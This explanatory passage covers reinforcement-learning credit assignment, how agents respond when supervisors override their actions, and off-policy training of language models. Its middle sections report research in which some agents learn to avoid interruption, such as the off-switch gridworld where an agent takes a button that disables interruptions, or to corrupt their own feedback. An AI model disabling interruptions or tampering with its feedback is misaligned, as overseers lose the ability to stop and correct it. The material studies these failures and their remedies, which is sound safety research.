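The conditional probabilities that led to buying the ticket give the right answer if the algorithm uses them to assign credit instead of to choose actions. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) trains a second network to guess, from the state and a later outcome, which action the agent took. It then multiplies the reward by the hindsight ratio, the action's probability given the outcome divided by its probability under the policy. If an agent buys a ticket half the time, the lottery's ratio after a win is 1/0.5 = 2, and its credit is 20. But only one choice in 200 leads to a win, so the average credit is 0.1. The safe action gets a credit of 10 half the time, or 5 on average.

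The ratio is defined for every action, including those the agent didn't take. Suppose a room contains a reward of 1. The agent can try the left door, which sticks half the time, try the right door, which always opens, or walk away. This time it goes left and gets in. The table shows how this one success changes the logits, before multiplying by the learning rate.

| Action | Probability under the policy | Chance of reaching the room | Probability given that the agent reached it | Hindsight ratio | Push from hindsight credit | Push from REINFORCE |
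|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | +0.15 | +0.40 |
| Right door | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| Walk away | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

REINFORCE makes the right-hand door less likely, although it is the better way in. Hindsight credit raises its logit as much as it raises the logit of the door the agent used. An action that makes no difference to the chance of reaching the room would have a ratio of 1 and get no push. In a neural network, the credit for the right-hand door also strengthens features that favour that door, even though the agent used a different one.

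If the ratios are exact, the two methods produce the same average update to every logit, but crediting untaken actions can achieve the same learning from fewer attempts. However, the second network can predict that the right-hand door leads to the room only because the agent has used that door before or because the network has generalised from similar cases.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on small diagnostic problems. In one, the agent could take a long path to a goal or jump straight there at any point. When the policy rarely chose the shortcut, ordinary estimates of the shortcut's value became unreliable, while hindsight estimates stayed closer to the true value.

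### Would the reward have come anyway?

The original method can fail when the outcome is too detailed. Suppose the agent uses the left-hand door and the state inside the room records this. Given that state, the probability of the left-hand door is 1, and the ratio for the right-hand door is 0. The pushes are then exactly those of REINFORCE. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) proves that this happens whenever every sequence of actions leads to a different state. Camera images and other detailed observations come close to meeting that condition.

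Counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA) estimates whether the agent would still have got the reward if it had acted differently. It calculates the ratio from the reward, or from learned features of the rewarding object, instead of from the whole state. Both doors lead to the same reward, so COCOA restores credit to the right-hand door.

Meulemans and colleagues tested COCOA in a corridor where the agent could pick up a key at the start. It then collected apples of varying value and, if it had the key, could open a treasure door at the end. State-based hindsight credited the key for the apples too, because the later states showed whether the agent was carrying it. With a hundred steps between key and door, and exact ratios instead of learned ones, state-based hindsight barely beat REINFORCE, while COCOA solved the task almost immediately. The reward-based version of COCOA did worse when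 some apples were worth as much as the treasure, because it couldn't distinguish them. The version that used learned features didn't have this problem.

COCOA still treats the reward that immediately follows an action as REINFORCE would. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can obscure the useful signal. In the paper's test task, only the first of 50 actions matters, and it changes the final reward by 0.04. The other rewards are random, either −0.08 or 0.12. Applying the hindsight ratio to immediate rewards as well made learning much faster. But when rewards closely followed the actions that caused them, as in a lunar-landing game, an ordinary method with a critic learned faster and reached higher scores.

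These methods can credit actions the agent didn't take, but they depend heavily on on-policy data. The probability that the agent used the left door, given that it is in the room, changes whenever the policy changes. Ramesh and colleagues note that the second network therefore usually trains only on the latest experience and can't reliably use a replay buffer.

There is also some disagreement about what credit should measure. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) consider an agent that first chooses between two branches. On the skill branch, its last action determines whether it gets a reward of 1 or nothing, while on the luck branch a coin toss does. If the agent acts at random, both branches give an average reward of 0.5, so comparing averages gives the first choice no credit on either. Li, Lee and Bareinboim think the first choice should get more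 credit for a success on the skill branch than for one on the luck branch. Their method works out what would have happened in a recorded episode if some actions had been replaced, keeping the recorded chance events that the replacements don't affect. It learned faster than earlier methods in small test environments. However, the skill branch is better only for an agent that can learn to choose the right last action, not for one that will go on acting at random.

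## What does an agent learn when a supervisor replaces its actions?

When a safety driver takes the wheel, the car's policy selects one movement but the driver makes another, and the reward depends on what the driver did. Some algorithms learn to avoid situations where a driver would intervene, while others learn to drive as if nobody would ever intervene. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) worked out which algorithms learn each behavior.

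### Two policies for one agent

The standard model of reinforcement learning, called a Markov decision process, assumes that the action the policy selects is the one that happens. Langlois and Everitt drop that assumption by adding one function:

P_A(a | π, s)

A Modified-Action Markov Decision Process adds to the usual Markov Decision Process the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent has policy π. The agent proposes actions from π, which is called the virtual policy. The executed actions, after any replacement, follow the empirical policy, so this is the behaviour policy. Rewards and next states depend only on the executed action.

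Because the function takes the whole policy as input, it can describe a supervisor who inspects the network before letting it act, as well as one who reacts to a single proposed action. It also covers unintended changes, such as those caused by a worn motor or by errors from compressing a network to fit small hardware.

### A guard in a small grid

Suppose an agent starts in cell S. To the east is a guarded cell G, and east of G is a goal that gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. South of G is an exit that gives a reward of 2 and also ends the episode. The agent can instead go north from S and reach the goal by a detour of four moves. Whenever the agent is in G, the guard sends it south, whatever action it proposes. The guard was added after the agent had learned that going east from G gives a reward of 10.

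With a discount of 0.9, the detour is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Going east from S would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 without the guard, but is worth only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 with it.

Evolution strategies test slightly altered policies and move towards those that collect more reward. Here they settle on the detour, which scores 7.29 against 1.8 for the alternative. Langlois and Everitt's first proposition is that a policy maximises reward in this sense exactly when it is the best policy given the supervisor's replacements.

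Q-learning reaches the opposite result. Each time the guard intervenes, the agent records that it went south from G and got 2. This leaves the estimate for going east from G at 10, so the estimate for going east from S is

Q(S, east) = 0 + 0.9 × max(10, 2) = 9

The agent heads for the guard every time and collects 1.8. More redirections don't help, because they don't show what would happen if the agent went east from G. The second proposition generalises this. The equations that Q-learning solves don't contain P_A, so their solution is the policy that would be best if nobody replaced any actions.

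Sarsa's target uses the value of the next action instead of the maximum, and the next action can now be either the one the policy proposes or the one that is executed. Virtual Sarsa uses the proposed action in G, which is east, and values going east from S at 9. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action, which is south, and values the same move at 1.8. The third proposition is that virtual Sarsa has the same solution as Q-learning. The fourth is that, for any fixed policy, empirical Sarsa's equation gives the true value of taking an action and then following the executed policy.

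Empirical Sarsa still doesn't adapt completely. It accounts for replacements in later states but not for the replacement of its current proposal. If the agent somehow reached G, it would propose going east, because it estimates 10 for east and 2 for the other action.

The agent may also never settle on a policy. Langlois and Everitt give an example in which no policy is optimal under its own action values. The example has one state and three actions. The first action gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, the second gives −2 and ends it, and the third gives 1 and lets the agent choose again. The supervisor replaces the third action with the second, but only if the policy always chooses the third. As long as the policy sometimes chooses another action, the third has the highest value. Once the policy always chooses the third, that action's value drops to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, where 0.9 is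 the discount factor, and the first action has a higher value.

### Interruptions and the 2017 gridworlds

This work grew out of a question about emergency stops. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, imagine a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside, which is more important. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of the task, it has more reason to stay indoors. Deleting the interrupted episodes is also likely to introduce a bias, since the robot would then have data only from dry days.

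Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of the agent's policy, as if the agent had decided to act differently. They call an agent safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the policy that would be best if there were no further interruptions. They prove that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa does not. Sarsa gains it if its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, a rule Langlois and Everitt later called virtual Sarsa.

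The proof for Q-learning assumes that every action keeps happening in every state. If the guard had been in G from the start, the estimate for going east from G would have stayed at its initial value, say 0. The best known option there would have been south, at 2, and Q-learning would have taken the detour just as empirical Sarsa does. Langlois and Everitt make the same assumption in their convergence theorems, and they point out that random exploration does not guarantee it, since a supervisor can overrule random actions too.

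Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to let some interruptions fail, with a probability that falls towards zero. In one schedule they prove sufficient, an interruption after t steps succeeds with probability 1 − c/log t. With c = 1, about 7% of interruptions would fail after a million steps, which is a high failure rate for an emergency stop. A smaller c makes failures rarer but gives the agent less experience of the blocked actions.

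Leike, Martic and colleagues tested the idea with neural networks in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In their off-switch task, the direct route to a goal passes through a cell where the agent has a 50% chance of being held until the episode ends. A longer route crosses a button that disables the interruptions. A2C, an on-policy method that combines a policy gradient with a critic, learned to take the longer route. Rainbow, the extended DQN from the replay experiments, was indifferent to the interruptions.

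In a second task, the agent could collect gold worth 50 and drink whisky on the way for an extra 5. After it drank, 90% of its moves were random. Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version of Rainbow with Sarsa's target learned to avoid it. Leike and colleagues attributed both results to the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning, since only on-policy methods adapt to what the agent actually does.

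### Why the off-policy label does not predict the result

Langlois and Everitt reject that explanation. They classify Virtual Sarsa as on-policy because it draws its next action from the current policy, but it behaves like Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also both on-policy, but they can learn different policies from each other. What an algorithm learns depends on the equations it satisfies in the long run and whether the replacements appear in them.

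The table compares the hand calculation with Langlois and Everitt's own experiments on the off-switch task and a smaller version of the whisky task.

| Method | Value of going east from S | First move from S | Disables interruptions? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | 1.8 | North | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | 1.8 | North | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | 9 | East | No | Yes |
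| Q-learning | 9 | East | No | Yes |

The experiments match the theory, although individual runs of virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies on the off-switch task. Langlois and Everitt think the fixed step size probably caused this.

It is debatable whether virtual Sarsa is on-policy, because it evaluates the proposed policy using data from the executed one, which is off-policy learning by the usual definition. But calling it off-policy would not make the rule work, because the label still wouldn't separate empirical Sarsa from evolution strategies. Rainbow, in the 2017 study, is another awkward case. Leike and colleagues turned off its multi-step returns because, with three-step returns, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. It would still have been learning from a replay buffer, but its targets would have included some of the random moves that followed drinking.

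### Which action goes into the record

The result for Q-learning reverses if the agent records the action it proposed instead of the one executed. Each intervention in G then enters the data as "went east, got 2". The estimated value of going east falls to 2 in G and 1.8 in S, so the agent takes the detour. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow trained on the executed action, and its indifference to interruptions depended on that change.

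REINFORCE learns to take the detour whichever action is recorded, because in S the agent's own choices are executed and going north brings the higher return. What it learns in G depends on the record. If the data contains the executed actions, the agent goes south and gets 2 on every recorded visit, so the update makes going south more likely. The agent learns to imitate the guard, and would probably continue after the guard left. If the data contains the proposed actions, they all earn 2, so the average update is zero.

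Langlois and Everitt also tried REINFORCE in a one-step task with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, where the supervisor mostly executed the actions that the policy gave low probability. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst action and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE proposed the best two actions about equally often and earned −0.54, less than any of the others. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to later work.

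Recording the agent's proposed actions loses information, which is a practical problem in robotics, where a safety filter often replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If the highest safe speed is 50, proposals of 60 and 90 both become 50 and earn the same reward, so the learner can't tell from the reward that 60 was closer to the limit. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They found that it does more harm when the filter is part of the policy, with gradients passing through it, than when the learner treats the filter as part of the environment. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, which encourages the learner to propose safe actions.

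### Ignoring damage as well as supervision

In the table, every agent that leaves the interruptions on also drinks the whisky. A Q-learning agent values drinking at 5 points plus the value of walking straight to the gold, even though it will move erratically after drinking. The equations ignore any difference between the action the agent proposes and the action that is executed, whether the difference comes from a supervisor or from damage the agent has done to itself.

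A designer can get both cases right by recording the executed action when a supervisor intervenes and the proposed action when a fault in the machine changes it. Q-learning then treats the random moves as part of how the world responds and learns to avoid the whisky. But the designer must know in advance which changes come from a supervisor and which come from a fault. Langlois and Everitt add that the approach works only if the change depends on what the policy proposes in the current state, and not on the rest of the policy.

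An agent that ignores replacements also earns less reward for as long as they continue. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tasks, the reward had a flaw and a supervisor stopped agents that tried to exploit it. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept trying and earned close to −3 per episode, although doing the task as intended would have earned close to 2. Langlois and Everitt consider these two arguably the most preferable agents in the comparison, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

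Whether an agent should adapt to having its actions replaced depends partly on how long the replacements will last. If a person overrides a car only during training, the car should not learn to rely on those overrides. If a safety filter is permanent, it makes more sense to adapt. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a robot that learned without its filter and acts suboptimally once the filter is on, and proposes retraining the robot's values in a simulation that includes the filter. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studies drones whose supervisors temporarily take control. Its model records who chose each executed action and gives each supervisor a probability of returning control that can depend on how long the override has lasted.

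### Asking about one action and taking another

Decoupled approval deliberately separates the executed action from the credited one. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues designed it for agents whose actions can corrupt their own feedback (*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, 2020). The supervisor scores how desirable an action is, including its long-term consequences, so the agent just looks for the action with the highest score. In each state, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It executes one and asks the supervisor about the other, and the update changes the probability only of the action the agent asked about.

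Suppose the supervisor gives a useful action a score of 1 and a corrupting action a score of 0, but executing the corrupting action adds 10 to the score the agent receives. The agent chooses each action half the time. If it is scored on the actions it executes, it gets 1 for the useful action and 10 for the corrupting one, so the expected policy gradient for the corrupting action's logit is 0.5 × 0.5 × (10 − 1) = 2.25.

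With decoupling, the score includes the extra 10 half the time, whichever action the agent asked about. The average scores are 6 for the useful action and 5 for the corrupting one, so the push toward the corrupting action is 0.5 × 0.5 × (5 − 6) = −0.25, the same as it would be without corruption. The corruption acts like a noisy baseline because the executed action receives no credit for the score that follows it. The action asked about and the action executed both come from the current policy, so the policy-gradient version needs no importance ratio.

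The Q-learning version needs a correction because the policy changes during training. When the agent favours the corrupting action, it both executes that action and asks about it more often. Inflated scores therefore go disproportionately to the corrupting action's estimate, even though the agent draws the two actions independently at every step. Uesato and colleagues fix this by dividing the step size by the probability of asking about that action. With the correction, the agent preferred the useful action on more than 80% of steps in 98 of 100 runs of a small example like this one. It did so in 15 runs without the correction and in none without decoupling.

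They also trained agents to collect apples in a three-dimensional world where the distance between two blocks stored the feedback, so moving a block changed the feedback. The table gives the share of episodes in which the feedback was substantially wrong and the average true return.

| Training method | Episodes with corrupted feedback | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
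| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing reward with approval, so that the agent no longer benefits from setting up later opportunities to corrupt the feedback. Decoupling then cut the remaining corruption by at least half. It brought the policy-gradient agent's corruption rate down to that of an agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks. These results are averages of only two runs per method, and the approval scores came from a network already trained on the true reward. A person's approval would probably be less reliable.

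The guarantee assumes that corruption shifts the score by the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real situations. If executing an action raises the scores only for questions about that same action, the corruption no longer cancels out, and the action again receives some undeserved credit.

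## How much of language-model training is off-policy, and what does it reinforce?

Almost all reinforcement learning of language models is at least slightly off-policy by the strict definition in OpenAI's course, under which on-policy updates use only data from the newest version of the policy. Most researchers use a looser definition, by which very little of it is off-policy. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls the field overwhelmingly on-policy, because the usual methods generate fresh answers, train on them for a few updates and discard them.

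For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The reward usually comes at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A rollout is one complete answer, recorded for training. GRPO, a widely used descendant of PPO, samples a group of rollouts for each prompt and gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, which is the rollout's reward minus the group's average. It usually also divides by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, if two answers out of eight are correct, each token in a correct answer gets 0.75 and each token in a wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

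### Several updates from one batch

Software generates text most efficiently in large batches, but training takes much more memory per answer and works better in small ones. PPO and GRPO therefore often make several updates from one batch of generated answers, and only the first update is strictly on-policy.

In *RAPID*, Huang, Anupam and colleagues (2025) made four or eight updates per batch, using importance ratios to correct for the difference between the model that generated the batch and the model being updated. With a half-billion-parameter model on short programming tasks, eight updates per batch cut training time from 19 minutes to 13, compared with an ordinary policy gradient. The model solved 11.1% of the tasks at the first attempt instead of 6.4%, give or take about two points on each figure. On mathematics problems, four updates per batch cut 35 minutes from a training time of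 nearly five hours, and the model scored 29.5% instead of 30.6%. Small models seem to lose little or no accuracy when each batch is reused a few times.

### Generating while the model trains

Answers vary greatly in length, so a system that waits for the slowest answer in each batch leaves much of its hardware idle. Asynchronous systems let some machines keep generating while others train. As a result, the model may be updated between generating an answer and training on it, and the number of those updates is called staleness. Some systems also pause a long answer at a token limit and resume it after the model has changed. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *BAPO* that a single answer can then come from several versions of the model.

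*GAC* (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems at several levels of staleness. Training was stable at a staleness of 0, but collapsed around step 220 at a staleness of 8, around step 150 at 16 and around step 130 at 32. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) finds that lowering the learning rate, which makes each update smaller, can make training stable but can also merely postpone the collapse, so a run that is still improving may already be unstable.

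A small amount of staleness looks much less harmful. *DORA* (2026) describes an asynchronous system that limits staleness to 3. Fresh rollouts were correct 58.9% of the time and rollouts one update old 55.6%, but the older ones were also 47% longer, because long answers to hard problems are the most likely to be unfinished when an update arrives. The accuracy gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. However, the paper measured difficulty by pass rate, so matching on it may have removed some of the gap automatically. The comparison also measures only the quality of the answers, not the effect of training on them.

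Discarding old data is also risky because longer rollouts tend to be staler. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that rejecting the stalest rollouts can remove the harder problems and bias training towards short, easy ones.

### The same weights, different probabilities

Training can be off-policy even when the weights are up to date. Most systems generate text with one program, built for speed, and calculate gradients with another. The two programs add the same numbers in different orders and round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. As *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, this makes nominally on-policy rollouts off-policy for the training program.

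These differences are tiny on average but occasionally large. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which the generating program continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training program, with the same weights, gave a higher probability to a colon and a line break. For a few tokens per batch, the two programs' probabilities differed by a factor of almost 2.7.

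To test whether this mismatch matters, the researchers built a generating program whose probabilities match the training program's exactly. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model with REINFORCE, making one update per batch so that the weights were never stale. The runs differed only in whether the two programs' probabilities matched. The average training reward reached 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 with the standard generating program, but kept rising to 0.753 with the matching one.

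Another test checked whether each update changed token probabilities in the intended direction. During the first ten steps of training a small model, 17.3% of tokens moved the wrong way, with some rewarded tokens becoming less likely and some penalised ones more likely. No tokens moved the wrong way with the matching program.

### What the mismatch strengthens

A mismatch can teach the model to prefer one token over another even when the choice makes no difference to the reward. Suppose the generating program gives token B a probability of 0.52, the training program gives it 0.50, and there is one alternative. The answer is going well, so whichever token comes next, the advantage is 1. On-policy, the expected push on B's logit would be zero. Here it is

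0.52 × 1 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.02

If the answer has already gone wrong and the advantage is −1, the push is −0.02. The model therefore learns to imitate the generating program's rounding errors when an answer is going well, and to do the opposite when it is going badly. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) analyses this term, which other researchers had named the drift. Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't remove the drift, because the advantages average zero over the whole prompt but not at each point within an answer.

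A stale generating program causes the same drift, but the drift compounds. A biased update moves the model further from the one generating the data, which makes the next update more biased. Rounding errors, by contrast, stay about the same size throughout training.

Li, Zhou and Lan compared the two causes by training a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 steps on an arithmetic puzzle. In one set of runs, the program that generated the text stored the current weights at low precision. In the other, it kept the initial weights throughout. The untrained model solved 8.2% of test puzzles, and on-policy training raised that to 46.5%. Score centering is a correction that subtracts the drift directly.

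| Correction | Accuracy with low-precision generation | Accuracy with stale generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped importance ratio | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Corrections almost eliminated the damage from low precision, but even with the best of them, training on stale samples fell well short of on-policy training. *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out that making the two programs agree exactly wouldn't help with staleness either. Li, Zhou and Lan's own method copies the new weights to the generating program whenever the importance ratios become too uneven. On a larger model, this prevented collapses that clipping alone did not.

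### Penalties are less precise than rewards

Unlike a reward, a penalty doesn't specify which answer should become more likely. The probability it removes has to go to other answers. If the penalised answer was already unlikely, the main effect is to strengthen whichever answers were already most likely, as with the rarely chosen action in the earlier policy-gradient example.

Suppose a model responds to a question with a vague answer (A) 90% of the time, a good answer (B) 9%, and a bad answer (C) 1%. The next table shows the effect of one update with a step size of 1, which is large but keeps the arithmetic simple.

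| Response | Before | After rewarding B | After penalising C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (vague) | 90% | 61.0% | 95.6% |
| B (good) | 9% | 37.3% | 4.3% |
| C (bad) | 1% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Penalising C lowers its probability by less than one percentage point but lowers B's by almost five, although the update contained no information about B. A second identical penalty reduces B to 1.8%. A gains the probability that all the other responses lose, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. In a real model, the response that gains only has to be likely already, and it may be unrelated to the penalised one. On-policy training seldom penalises responses as unlikely as C, but training on stale or borrowed data can do so repeatedly.

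Xi and colleagues found that penalised tokens dominate the updates in GRPO. Models write longer answers to harder problems, so failures contain more tokens, and early in training most answers fail. PPO-style clipping makes the imbalance worse. With an upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio of new to old probability, a rewarded token that starts at a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes its gradient. This makes it hard for rare tokens that led to success to become common, and the model's choices grow less varied.

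The method, called adaptive-clipping BAPO here because another method has the same name, changes the clipping limits for each update. It raises the upper limit from 1.2 to as much as 3, so that more rewarded tokens count, and the lower limit from 0.6 to as much as 0.9, so that fewer penalised tokens count. It stops raising them when rewarded tokens account for at least 40% of the objective. The following scores are averages over 16 attempts at two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

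| Model and test | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | Adaptive-clipping BAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 66.9 | 69.2 | 70.8 |
| 7 billion parameters, AIME 2025 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 62.5 |
| 32 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 87.1 |
| 32 billion parameters, AIME 2025 | 78.1 | 78.8 | 80.0 |

Each year's competition has 30 problems, so the gains over GRPO amount to one problem or less. The method also beat GRPO at every level of staleness that Xi and colleagues tried. In a separate test, raising only the upper limit improved performance, while loosening the lower limit, which admits more penalties on unlikely tokens, made it worse. This is what we would expect from the three-response example.

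### Training on fixed preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is the main offline method for language models. Its data consists of prompts with two recorded responses, one of which a person or another model preferred. The model generates nothing during training, and the responses may come from entirely different models. For a preferred response w and a rejected one l, the loss is

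−log σ(β · [log π(w)/π₀(w) − log π(l)/π₀(l)])

Here π is the model being trained, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls as the gap between the two terms widens, whether or not the preferred response becomes more likely.

If B is the preferred response in the example, C is the rejected one and each has its own logit, DPO raises B and lowers C. But two responses to the same prompt usually share many features. Suppose the logits of B and C both depend on a single weight, through a feature whose activity is 1 for B and 2 for C. DPO can then widen the gap between them only by lowering that weight. Lowering it by 1 reduces C from 1% to 0.1%, but it also reduces B from 9% to 3.5%, and A rises to 96%. The loss improves because B is now about 24 times as likely as C, instead of 9 times, even though the model is less likely to give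 the preferred response.

Ren and Sutherland used the squeezing effect to explain why long DPO training on off-policy pairs can make even preferred responses less likely. The probability can move to a response that is not in the data, so training gives no feedback on how good that response is, much as the passive Atari agents got no feedback on untried actions.

### Replaying old answers and old questions

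Experience replay has been standard in game-playing agents since DQN but remains uncommon in language-model training. Yang and colleagues list six language-model methods that use it. One mixes earlier correct answers into every update, and another reuses a stored success only when every new attempt at a task has failed.

In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) first tried ordinary prioritised replay, choosing old rollouts according to the size of their reward. The priorities didn't fall with age, so training kept reusing rollouts from much older versions of the model. Their method, FreshPER, multiplies each priority by exp(−age/τ), where age is measured in training steps and τ is usually 500, so a rollout's priority halves about every 350 steps.

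They justify this with the effective sample size, the number of on-policy samples that would be as informative as a set of weighted off-policy ones. For n samples it is n/(1 + V), where V is the variance of the importance ratios. In the earlier example of ten choices in a row, V was about 140, so 1,000 recorded sequences were as informative as about seven on-policy ones. Ma and colleagues show that the effective sample size is at most n · exp(−D), where D is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two policies differ. If D grows steadily during training, old data becomes exponentially less useful.

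The table gives the best score each method reached. The models had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters.

| Task | On-policy | Ordinary prioritised replay | FreshPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with a search engine | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| AIME problems, up to three attempts | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle), simple | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| Sokoban, hard | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 |
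| Frozen lake, text | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| Frozen lake, images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| Geometry questions with diagrams | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

Ordinary prioritised replay did worse than no replay on all seven tasks, and FreshPER did best on all seven. On simple Sokoban, slowing the decay to a τ of 1,500 brought the score back down to −0.90. Rainbow, by contrast, had benefited from Atari data up to 2.5 million updates old. Part of FreshPER's advantage may come from extra training, since it made two replay updates per round of on-policy training. But extra updates can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary prioritised replay, the same method without the decay, did worse than no replay.

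*Buffer Matters* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the other BAPO, which stores prompts as well as answers. The method builds each training batch from recent rollouts for prompts that the model gets right only some of the time, and from the current model's new answers to prompts it used to fail. If the batch still has room, the method adds good rollouts from the last three steps.

Training with this replay-based BAPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on five mathematics tests from 48.9% to 56.0%, compared with 51.6% for GRPO. DAPO, an on-policy method, reached 54.2% but generated more than two and a half times as many rollouts. GRPO's average was the same when a copy of the model up to five steps old generated the answers. RePO, which replays stored answers, reached 50.5%, slightly below GRPO.

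Wan and colleagues also tested the method on an arithmetic puzzle with parts of it removed. The full version scored 60.3%. It scored 51.6% without the reused answers and 47.8% without the old questions, slightly below GRPO. Replaying the old questions therefore helped more than reusing answers. The current model writes new answers to those questions, so the update reinforces what it does when it finally solves a problem, rather than what an older version did.

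Almost all of these methods are policy gradients, and they usually rely on importance ratios. In other areas, off-policy learning more often uses a critic that learns from replayed data, as Q-learning and DDPG do. Yang and colleagues found a few value-based methods for language models, but describe actor-critic methods with off-policy critics as unexplored. A critic is often as large as the language model, and it would have to handle a vocabulary of 32,000 to 150,000 tokens. Language-model training therefore makes little use of Q-learning's ability to credit a route that nobody took. That ability might also be less useful for language models, since two answers reach the same state only if their text up to that point is identical.

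### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Replay can't help with a problem the model has never solved, but a developer can add an answer from a stronger model. LUFFY, one of the methods Yang and colleagues describe, puts such demonstrations into the same group as the model's own attempts. If eight attempts fail and the demonstration succeeds, the group's average reward is 1/9, so the demonstration gets an advantage of 0.89 and each failed attempt gets −0.11. Training therefore reinforces the stronger model's answer and penalizes the model's own failed attempts, whose advantages would all have been zero without the demonstration.

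An exact importance ratio would give almost no influence to a demonstration the model was unlikely to produce, so LUFFY uses a modified ratio. CHORD treats imitation as a separate loss term whose weight changes during training. With both methods, the model learns to reproduce the demonstrations, which may carry traits of their author unrelated to solving the problem.

### Continuing from someone else's solution

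PrefixRL uses successful answers without training the model to reproduce them. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, give the model a problem and the first part of a correct solution, and the model writes the rest. The training program calculates no gradient for the borrowed tokens, so only the model's own continuation gets credit. The borrowed part still affects which states the model learns in.

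The main experiment used 1,000 problems on which an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama had failed all 512 attempts. Further sampling produced one correct solution to each problem, and each solution was cut at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. Training used these partial solutions along with the original problems. On AIME 2025, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. With the same total computation, that was about 12 points better than the strongest alternative, which first imitated the correct solutions and then used ordinary reinforcement learning.

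The model also improved on whole problems when it trained only on partly solved ones, an effect Setlur and colleagues call back-generalization. Suppose a solution has a difficult first step and a long second half. In a table with a separate entry for each state, training on the second half would leave the first step unchanged. In a neural network, the same weights contribute to both, so training on the second half can also change the first step. The effect took longer to appear when the model saw only very long prefixes.

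A model can learn by continuing another policy's prefixes while abandoning that policy's strategy, so this training was not just indirect imitation. In one problem, many of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first so did nearly 90% of the model's continuations. That share fell steadily during training, while an approach using a theorem of Dirichlet, which began in under 2% of answers, became more common. The same changes appeared when the model started the problem without a prefix. This evidence comes from keyword counts on two problems, so it is a poor guide to how often this happens.

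A further experiment replaced the partial solution with a complete solution to a different problem. When the two problems could be solved in similar ways, training on the first with the second's solution included raised the success rate within four attempts to 63% on the first problem and 60% on the second, which the model had only read. Training on the first problem without the added solution raised its success rate to 18%. When the problems were unrelated, adding the solution made little difference.

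### Does on-policy data change a model less?

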